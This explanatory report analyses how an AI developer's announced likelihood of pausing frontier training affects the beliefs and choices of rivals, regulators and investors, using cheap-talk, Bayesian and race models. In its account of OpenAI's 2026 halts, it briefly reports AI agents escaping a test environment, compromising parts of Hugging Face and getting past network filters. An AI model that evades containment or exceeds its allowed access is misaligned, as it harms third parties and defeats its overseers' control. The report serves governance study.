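# How a developer's announced likelihood of pausing changes rivals', regulators' and employees' behavior

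## What is an announced likelihood of pausing, and who has given one?

An announced likelihood of pausing is an AI developer's public statement of how likely it is to pause. Developers here are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. A pause is a developer's deliberate halt, for safety reasons, of some or all training or deployment of its frontier models. Training includes pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data, and then reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Deployment begins when customers, or the company's own staff, start to use the model.

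The subject became practical in 2026, when OpenAI halted parts of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November. Both companies commented on whether they would stop again. Unlike most forecasters, a developer that announces a 30% chance of pausing controls the event it is predicting, and rivals, officials and staff may act on the announcement.

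### Forecasts, pledges and intentions

A hypothetical example helps distinguish several kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. Suppose a company, Developer A, announces a probability q of 20% that it will halt its largest training run for at least 30 days, for safety reasons, within 12 months.

An announced likelihood of pausing is a self-forecast: a statement, in numbers or words, of how likely the speaker is to do something within their own power. If Developer A announces a 20% chance of halting a run within twelve months and the run never stops, it has broken no promise. Its forecast could hardly even be called wrong, since it gave that outcome an 80% chance. A pledge, by contrast, is a commitment to act, with or without conditions, that a developer can keep or break. If Developer A had written "we will halt the run if our tests show that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks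 and our safeguards are not ready", anyone who saw the test results could ask whether the company had kept its word.

Readers cannot work out how likely a pause is from the text of a pledge alone, because they would not know the probabilities involved. Suppose Developer A's managers privately estimate a 25% chance that test results will meet the pledge's condition this year, a 60% chance that they would honor the pledge if the condition were met, and a 2% chance that they would pause for some other safety reason if it were not. The chance of a pause is then 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.165, or 16.5%. A reader who had these estimates but trusted the pledge completely would use 100% instead of 60% and get 26.5%.

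Statements of intention are looser still, because they describe what a speaker plans or favors without giving odds. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would advocate international approaches to determining when and how AI development should "slow or stop". This committed OpenAI to some lobbying at most, and a company can sincerely favor such an arrangement while thinking it improbable.

Finally, people outside a company also forecast what it will do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the research blog of the governance institute GovAI, Williams and Freund mention that they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. They don't make that decision and can only weigh evidence about it. Developer A's 20% partly reflects its managers' doubt about what their tests will show and partly their own indecision, and they could move it to 0% or 100% by deciding.

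### Which halt would count

Developer A's figure is meaningful only because its definition specifies what would stop, for how long, why and by when. For example, a two-week halt of some reinforcement learning is at least as likely as an open-ended halt of all frontier training that lasts two weeks or more, because the larger halt would include the smaller one. Developer A could coherently give the smaller halt a 70% probability and the larger one 1%. A headline reporting a 70% "chance of pausing" would then be accurate but would mislead almost all readers.

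Whether a halt counts as a pause also depends on the reason for it. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI was weighing a voluntary safety pause just as it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. It stopped taking them to preserve computing capacity for existing customers. That is an ordinary commercial reason, so the closure is not a pause in the sense used here. A developer short of computing power might be tempted to describe a halt it needed anyway as caution, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether caution was the real reason.

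Frontier companies now prefer the word "pacing", which leaves open whether they will stop anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "pacing does not mean halting model training". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses the word to mean giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. But a month earlier, OpenAI had used the same word in the title of a statement announcing that it had halted some of its training.

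### The record from 2023 to 2026

No frontier developer has published a number for its own chance of pausing. Developers have instead given verbal likelihoods, which are described in words, or implied ones, which readers must infer from a policy or from conduct.

The earliest likelihood on record is implied by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), issued in September 2023, which was the first published company framework for managing catastrophic risks from frontier models. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards were late. A footnote allowed an exception, which originally covered only an "extreme emergency",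 such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of this policy at Anthropic, gave information in February 2026 that helps estimate how likely a pause it implied. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of capabilities that would likely cross the higher thresholds within two years. Readers generally took the policy to require Anthropic, at that point, to protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar. Anyone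 who expected Anthropic to follow the old policy as written, without using the escape clause, should therefore have expected a long pause with roughly that "reasonable probability". Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely, so they evidently did not expect Anthropic to follow the policy that way.

Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause unilaterally before the question came up, in version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026. Its main argument was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a developer that stopped alone might cede the lead to less responsible ones. Anthropic kept its existing protections and recast several of the more demanding ones as recommendations to the whole industry. The implied likelihood of a pause fell, though nobody at the company said by how much. Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether Anthropic would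 pause even if it could not meet the commitments it still makes on its own.

Karnofsky's post also states a likelihood in words, as his own view and not Anthropic's. He did not think that slowing down as much as the old policy demanded would be good for Anthropic on the merits. He thought a unilateral pause to "sound the alarm" might one day be the best option, but he opposed committing to one in advance because the choice would depend on the evidence and politics at the time. He added that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had been. That impression had led many readers to treat the policy's text as a "sacred cow" and to resent its revision.

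OpenAI also pledged to pause model development once a model reached the "Critical" level of risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical capabilities for cyberattack, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

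Eleven days later the company gave a fuller account in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it turned out to have stopped several different things:

- It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
- Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold, with no date for a start, while researchers used smaller runs to test safeguards and collect evidence of alignment.
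- Many Astra workloads were waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, although Astra work that already met the new standard went on.
- Before all this, OpenAI had temporarily stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It did so immediately after an incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

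Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviors that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI stopped a good deal of work but continued some Astra training, so whether it kept its pledge depends on how much has to stop to count as "pausing model development." Developer A's definition would also be hard to apply here. The two-week stop was shorter than the 30 days it requires. The hold on the largest run involved the right kind of run and might well have lasted long enough, but OpenAI had not started that run, and it is debatable whether a company can halt something it has not begun.

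Siddiqui reported that at an all-staff meeting in early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. He gave no odds of a pause, which other companies would have to join.

The next actual halt followed another incident, on September 20. An AI agent that OpenAI had meant to confine to a stored copy of the web during training found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further against attack. ChatGPT remained available to the public throughout. This halt was much broader than the one in August, and OpenAI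 tied its end to a condition instead of a date. It would count under a forecast like Developer A's only if the repair and the tests kept the largest run idle for at least 30 days.

The same forecast would not cover OpenAI holding back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Holding back a release on safety grounds pauses deployment but leaves a developer free to go on training.

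When OpenAI halted training in September, it also made the statement that comes closest to a frontier developer forecasting its own pauses. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and reports that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. "Expected" suggests a probability above one half. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from a Beijing business newspaper, reports the same announcement more weakly, saying that OpenAI does not rule out further temporary pauses, which would be true whether the probability was 5% or 95%. Both versions are paraphrases, and a number would have been reported more consistently. Neither gives a date, a length or a scope. A company that has halted training twice in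 three months will quite probably halt something again within a year. It is far less certain to pause its largest run for a month, and OpenAI gave no likelihood for that.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in parentheses that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed that AI could be built safely. This conditional pledge is in everyday words and includes no test for when the condition holds.

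In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says the delay is for better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and denies that any incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed.

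The parenthesis and the delay are different kinds of evidence. The parenthesis is close to what economists call "cheap talk", a statement the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. A "costly signal" is an act that is informative because an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating it. Amodei presented the delay in roughly these terms, as very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a costly signal if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to train in November, which outsiders cannot easily check.

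In a December 6 social media post, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally. He thought they should join a truly global and verifiable pause that included China. He called the chances of one "very low", particularly the chances of keeping it in place for long, but added that "we should try". "Very low" is a verbal forecast, but the event depends mostly on other companies and on governments, so Amodei was speaking largely as an outsider. His remark about Anthropic concerns what the company should do, but because he runs it, the remark implies a small chance of a unilateral pause. Anthropic was still in the six-week delay it had undertaken alone when he posted, so by "pause" he evidently meant something larger.

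People outside the companies have called for numerical risk estimates. In one online discussion among people concerned with AI safety, a participant suggested that each laboratory publish a page of them, and gave an invented example in which a company's leadership put the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at around 10%. Another participant worried that a company that was alone in publishing such figures would lose customers and attract regulators, while its competitors avoided both. The proposal under discussion also asked laboratories to name the observations that would make them strongly consider stopping, but nobody in the discussion asked how likely they were to stop.

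### Three audiences and two probabilities

If Developer A published its 20% likelihood of pausing, rival developers would have to decide whether to slow down, carry on or try to gain ground. Regulators and legislators would have to decide whether to require by law a pause that the company says it may make voluntarily. Employees would have to decide whether to stay, and how hard to press their managers when a safety problem arose.

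Responses to Developer A's forecast can change how likely it is to pause. The baseline probability is the chance that it would pause if it had announced nothing. The resulting probability is the chance that it will pause once everyone, including Developer A, has responded to the announcement. Suppose the baseline is 15%. The resulting probability might be 12% if rivals speed up on hearing the figure and Developer A's managers become more afraid of falling behind. It might instead be 25% because of consistency pressure, meaning the reputational, legal or internal consequences of acting differently from what one has announced.

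If a developer announces a probability q of pausing, r(q) is the resulting probability that it pauses. The announced figure is self-consistent, or a fixed point of r, when r(q) = q. Developer A's private estimate of its baseline may not be self-consistent. If its baseline is 15%, and publishing that figure leads staff and officials to act in ways that raise the probability of a pause to 18%, the company will have reported its baseline exactly but given the public a figure three percentage points too low.

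## How much should an outsider believe the figure?

Developer A's managers know more than anyone else about whether they would pause, but they have reasons to distort what they say. When new legislation is pending, they would like officials to think the company is very willing to pause. When they are raising money, they would like investors to think it will keep training. An outsider who hears "20%" has to judge how far these incentives have moved the figure from what the managers believe.

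### Why an interested speaker stays vague

Economists analyze this problem with models of cheap talk, in which the speaker loses nothing by speaking and the words bind nobody and can't be checked. Such words matter only if they change what a listener believes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a well-informed sender who messages a receiver, whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither party would gain by changing only its own behavior, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

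Suppose a regulator wants an accurate estimate of Developer A's chance of pausing, and at first considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Developer A wants the estimate to be ten points above the truth, so it wouldn't keep announcing its exact chance honestly. If the regulator believed whatever it heard, a developer with a true chance of 20% would announce 30%. Once the regulator learned to subtract ten points, the developer would announce 40%.

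The regulator can still believe a developer that says only "low" or "high". "Low" means a chance of pausing below 30%, and the regulator estimates 15%, the middle of that range. "High" means anything above 30%, and the regulator estimates 65%. A developer whose true chance is exactly 30% would like the regulator to think 40%, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Any other developer does better with the word that is true of it, so nobody gains by lying.

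If Developer A wanted to inflate the estimate by only five points, its messages could distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 13% and 47%. If it wanted to add 25 points or more, no message would convey anything. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one whose gain is always the listener's loss can reveal nothing useful. In the example, the flattering message, "high", is also less precise because it covers a much wider range than "low".

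The economist Jeremy Stein applied the model to a similar case, the US Federal Reserve's announcements about its future monetary policy, and found that they could be credible but not completely precise. Stein's result is theoretical and concerns a central bank, but the same logic applies here. When Developer A says "20%" where it could have said "low", the extra precision deserves little weight unless lying would hurt the developer. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A developer's figure is probably somewhere in between, since its own staff may know if the figure is wrong and reversing a public position can damage the developer.

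### One figure, two audiences

A published figure reaches officials and investors at the same time, and a second listener can make a speaker more or less honest. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when each happens. In their model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true, and two listeners each act on what they believe. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each listener, so a large reason to be honest with one can outweigh a small temptation to lie to the other.

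Suppose a developer is either willing or unwilling to pause. A willing developer tells the truth by announcing a high figure, and an unwilling one by announcing a low figure. The table gives invented values for what each would gain by telling the truth instead of lying.

| Listener | Willing developer | Unwilling developer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | +5 | −2 |
| Investors | −3 | +4 |
| Both, in public | +2 | +2 |

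In private, every developer would tell regulators that its likelihood of pausing is high and investors that it is low, so neither audience could believe the figure. In public, a developer does better by telling the truth, whether its true likelihood is high or low. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest that it may arise when a firm addresses both bond-raters, to whom it wants to look profitable, and a union, to which it wants to look poor.

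Opposite temptations from regulators and investors are not enough to keep developers truthful. If every developer had 5 at stake with regulators and 3 with investors, those willing to pause would gain 2 by being truthful, but unwilling ones would lose 2, so everyone would announce a high figure. Mutual discipline requires willing developers to care more about regulators and unwilling ones to care more about investors. Nobody has measured whether they do, but it is plausible, because a company that means to pause gains most from rules that would also stop its rivals, while one that means to carry on needs money for its next training run.

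Investors may not want a low figure, either. When Anthropic called for a global pause in 2026, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the suggestion a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" that was "perfectly timed for the IPO" (a company's first sale of shares to the public), according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. If talk of pausing makes a company look responsible, or its models look formidable, then investors and regulators both reward a high figure, and neither discourages the developer from overstating it.

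The second audience can also stop a developer from being honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose an agency wants the figure only to plan its staffing, and telling the truth is worth 2 to either kind of developer. In private, Developer A would be honest. But if investors were also listening, and a willing developer would lose 4 with them by giving a high figure, it would no longer admit to being willing, and the agency would learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of summit meetings, where negotiating entirely in public might leave "only vacuous posturing". Here a confidential briefing would be worth more than a public number, but under mutual discipline it would be worth less.

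Their model also suggests one reason no frontier developer has published a number. In their example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay at the firm as long as she thinks she has a fair chance, so the boss keeps both by saying nothing, even if an honest announcement would be believable. A developer may be in the same position. While its intentions are unclear, officials may hold off on legislation and investors may keep investing, but any clear figure risks prompting legislation or driving investors away. Another possible reason is that nobody at these companies has tried to work out a number.

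### How far a figure should move the estimate

A figure that many developers inflate can still carry some information. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much. Suppose that 30% of developers like Developer A are willing to pause and 70% are unwilling. A willing developer has a 60% chance of pausing over the next year, and an unwilling one has a 5% chance. Before hearing any announcement, a listener should put the chance that Developer A will pause at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215, or 21.5%.

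Now suppose each developer publishes either a high figure, such as 40%, or a low one, such as 5%. The willing publish the high figure 90% of the time. The unwilling do so 60% of the time, because it pleases officials. Out of 1,000 such developers:

- 690 publish the high figure, of whom 270 are willing and 420 unwilling. About 183 of them will pause, or 26.5%.
- 310 publish the low figure, of whom 30 are willing and 280 unwilling. About 32 of them will pause, or 10.3%.

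A listener who hears "40%" should therefore put the likelihood of a pause at about 26.5%, only five points higher than before the announcement. A low figure should lower the estimate by about eleven points. The low figure is more informative because willing developers seldom give it. Unwilling developers are four times as likely as willing ones to publish a low figure, while willing developers are only one and a half times as likely as unwilling ones to publish a high figure.

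Whether a figure is unflattering depends on the audience. If developers cared mainly about investors who disliked pauses, most would tend to announce low figures, and a high one would be surprising.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of such a policy. An Anthropic employee gains little with safety-minded readers by saying so, which is a reason to take the forecast seriously. But it also helped him defend a revision he had led, since dropping a commitment matters less if no company would have kept it. Six months later, after its Astra model came close to a threshold in a policy of this kind, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held one large training run for longer. Whether this contradicts Karnofsky's forecast depends on whether it counts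 as a significant slowdown.

### Verbal likelihoods and single outcomes

Since developers have given their likelihoods in words, listeners must also guess what number the speaker had in mind. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described this problem in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%. The colleagues who had agreed to the phrase told him they had meant anything from about 20% to about 80%.

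More systematic evidence comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its probability terms numerically, so that "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. On average, their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, and putting the numerical range next to the phrase reduced the gap. If readers interpret AI executives' words the same way, many will have thought Amodei's "very low" chance of a global pause was higher than he meant.

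A number removes that ambiguity, but a single outcome can't show that the number was wrong unless it was 0% or 100%. A forecast of 40%, for example, is consistent with either a pause or no pause that year.

The outcome is some evidence of whether the developer is willing to pause. In the Bayesian example, a listener who has heard a high figure thinks there is a 39% chance that the developer is willing. After a year without a pause, that should fall to about 21%, because an unwilling developer is much more likely to go a year without pausing. Testing the figure itself would take many forecasts. If a company said 40% ten times and never paused, a listener could reasonably conclude that its figures were too high, because accurate figures would produce that result only 0.6% of the time if the years were independent. But a twelve-month forecast yields only one result a year, and after ten years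 the company might have different managers and quite different models.

### What outsiders made of Anthropic's implied pause

Outsiders had more than two years to judge how likely Anthropic was to pause as its Responsible Scaling Policy implied, and some gave numerical estimates. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thought there was a reasonable chance that the policy's security requirements would make the company pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was more doubtful and set up a play-money prediction market on the question.

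An earlier copy of the market *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them ...* showed a 21% probability that those commitments would delay Anthropic's work on more powerful models by at least a month. A later copy showed 11%. One commenter feared that Anthropic might stop for a month or two, make a token effort on safety and resume. He saw only about a 5% chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems with the confidence the stakes called for.

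Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave lower odds for a more drastic event. In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (Metaculus, 2024), 85 forecasters put a 2.5% chance on any of the three companies announcing before 2026 that it would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. That forecast later fell to 0.1%. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), a narrower question about pauses before 2025 in response to dangerous capabilities, resolved "No" for all three companies.

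Low odds like these don't necessarily show distrust. A forecaster who fully expected Anthropic to honor its policy could still have thought a pause unlikely if he believed that no model would reach the relevant threshold in time or that the safeguards would be ready.

A safety case is a structured argument, which others can audit, that a system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, thought frontier companies had less than a 20% chance of producing such a case with high assurance if AI matching top human experts arrived within four years. He expected them to go ahead without one, because waiting until they could produce it would probably take many years and destroy a company's position at the frontier. He thought they would probably continue even if they believed their work carried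 a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe, though he expected some to stop if they believed the risk was above 50%.

Greenblatt also argued that a company that really meant to pause could explain its policy plainly to its employees and ask them to hold it to that policy. No company had done this or anything like it, which he took as some evidence that none would make such a costly pause. A company unwilling to pause would find this step dangerous, so not taking it suggests unwillingness, much as a low figure does.

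Other people reported their disbelief only after Anthropic had revised the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in it, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a separate commentary on the revision. A reader asked in reply where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty before the revision. Commenting on Karnofsky's post, Habryka recalled telling people for years that Anthropic could not achieve security against state-backed hackers and would change its requirements before it had to meet them. The 2023 market is dated evidence of his doubts about a pause, so his recollection deserves more weight than one without such evidence.

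Habryka also said that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Some outsiders read it that way too. In *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, co-executive director Sarah Myers West summarized the policy as a promise that Anthropic "would stop building" its tools if they advanced beyond its ability to control them. The doubters predicted Anthropic's behavior better than those who took the policy literally, since Anthropic withdrew the implied promise without ever pausing under it.

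### An actual pause as a signal

Halting a large training run costs much more than announcing a figure, so it should be more convincing. In the Bayesian example, willing developers pause twelve times as often as unwilling ones, so seeing a pause should raise a listener's confidence that a developer is willing from 30% to about 84%. A high figure raises it only to 39%. The pause is this convincing only if unwilling developers find it too expensive to stage one. If 30% of them passed off some other stoppage as a safety pause, seeing a pause would raise the listener's confidence only to about 46%.

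When OpenAI halted some of its training in August 2026, some Chinese internet users called the halt fashionable marketing, and another wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed real costs, including monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it covered. But outsiders knew of that cost only because OpenAI told them, so the disclosure was itself close to cheap talk. BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) reported that experts interviewed in Russia after the September halt doubted that OpenAI would really give up time to competitors and thought public relations might have played a part.

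Many people who want a developer to pause unilaterally care less about proving its sincerity than about alarming the world. They argue that governments have heard plenty of warnings from AI companies that kept building, but would find it much harder to dismiss a leading company that gave up billions of dollars. They expect officials would conclude that its researchers had seen something frightening, and might then act.

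Karnofsky replies that a pause could easily have the opposite effect. He expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone", in which they can no longer show that the risk is low but can't yet persuade others that it is high. Anthropic had already been in this position with a lesser danger. In May 2025 it adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused under those conditions would have little evidence to justify its decision, and Karnofsky thinks most people would see the pause as crying wolf. He adds that an offer to stop a race is more credible from the company that is winning it, and a company that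 pauses may soon lose its lead.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Because pausing is a sacrifice, it is good evidence that a developer sincerely believes in the danger. But sincere people can be mistaken, and a government deciding whether to act needs to know if the developer is right, which the size of the sacrifice can't settle. Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause, so he and its advocates differ mainly over how much a company would need to be able to show.

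The reactions to OpenAI in 2026 offer some evidence, though not about a long pause. After OpenAI held back a new model in late September, three academics commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and none called it a false alarm. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision and said the flaws could pose serious risks, but he wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules from governments and remarked that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Anthropic called for a global pause without halting its own work, and according to an analysis from Fudan University, the call was received less warmly than the company had hoped.

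OpenAI met much suspicion about its motives but little of the ridicule that Karnofsky predicted. However, it stopped training only briefly or in part, and it could point to specific incidents in which its models had broken out of their test environments. A company that stopped everything indefinitely, with only inconclusive test results as evidence, would need the public to take much more on trust.

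## What do rival developers do with the figure?

A rival can use Developer A's announced 20% chance of pausing to estimate how much competition it will face over the next year. It may decide that it has room to be more careful, or that it has a chance to get ahead. Its choice depends largely on how much it would gain by speeding up while Developer A was paused.

### A cautious rival and an opportunistic one

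Suppose a rival must choose between holding back and speeding up before it knows whether Developer A will pause. The table gives invented payoffs for two such rivals, which differ only in how much they would gain by speeding up during a pause.

| Rival's choice | If Developer A pauses | If Developer A continues |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (either rival) | 6 | 0 |
| Speed up (cautious rival) | 4 | 3 |
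| Speed up (opportunistic rival) | 10 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that the cautious rival gives to Developer A's pausing. The rival can expect 6p if it holds back and 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, if it speeds up. Holding back is better when p is above 0.6. The rival would rather not race, but its worst outcome is holding back alone, so it will hold back only if it thinks A is more likely than not to pause.

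The opportunistic rival can expect a payoff of 3 + 7p from speeding up and 6p from holding back. Speeding up is always better, by 3 + p, so a higher figure strengthens its incentive to speed up.

That keenness matters if speeding up has an extra cost. Suppose the opportunistic rival would first have to spend 3.25 on chips, so that it would speed up only if p was above 25%. In the earlier Bayesian example, a listener put the chance of a pause at 21.5% before any announcement and at 26.5% after hearing a figure of 40%. That increase would be enough to make the opportunistic rival buy the chips. The cautious rival would keep racing, because 26.5% is still far below its 60% threshold. A high figure that rivals mostly discount could therefore produce more racing and no extra restraint.

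Rivals might also treat the figure as evidence of danger. If Developer A's managers expect to pause because of something in their test results, a company training similar models may have the same problem. If this worry cuts the cautious rival's payoff from racing alongside Developer A from 3 to 1, the rival's threshold falls from 60% to about 33%. A developer that explained its figure might therefore influence cautious rivals more than one that published only the number.

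### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that, in this model, a firm that cuts safety to improve its odds of winning encourages its competitors to do the same.

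Suppose two teams each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and each knows how capable the other is. The highest safety level the leader can choose without falling behind is then equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, it accepts a 40% risk.

Amodei reasoned similarly in September 2026, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In the November passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

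Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. For the same two teams, with capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows how capable either one is, and averages 67% if both capabilities are public. Close races are more common than lopsided ones, and a team that knows the race is close cuts its safety precautions to almost nothing. In this case, the whole increase appears as soon as each team knows its own capability. Learning the rival's as well makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, but doesn't change the average risk.

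Developer A's figure might reveal its position as well as its intentions. A company with a long lead can pause without falling behind, so rivals could take a high figure as a sign that it is well ahead, or that its latest model has gone wrong.

Teams in that model choose once and cannot react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Of unrestrained racing and lasting restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when that risk is low, and only restraint when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. An announcement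 would have the most room to influence behavior in this middle range, although the firms in the model respond to progress, not forecasts.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind always races, even when the firms pace themselves. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. So a rival that sped up during Developer A's pause would not necessarily be exploiting it. If the rival were behind, it would speed up even in a race that both firms were keeping reasonably safe.

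Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Firms that can react to each other can deter cheating by watching for it, while teams that choose only once cannot. That difference explains why this result looks like the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. A forecast of pausing doesn't help much with detecting cheating, because it doesn't show what a company is training in the meantime.

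Li Gan's economics paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines how rivals respond when one laboratory commits to slowing down. In the paper's model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI systems more capable. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all.

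When one laboratory slows slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down too. With three or more laboratories, rivals also have a reason to speed up, because a little extra speed now adds more to their chance of winning. Gan shows that rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would be worth without it, where N is the number of laboratories, and speed up if it is worth less. With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. The threshold rises to three times with three laboratories and eight times with four.

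Gan's main example has three laboratories and a prize worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint. They slow down in response to a large one, but only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. When the three laboratories race, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. These numbers are illustrative, and Gan took the 75% from a published scenario. The example also assumes a commitment, so a 20% chance of a 30-day halt should influence rivals less.

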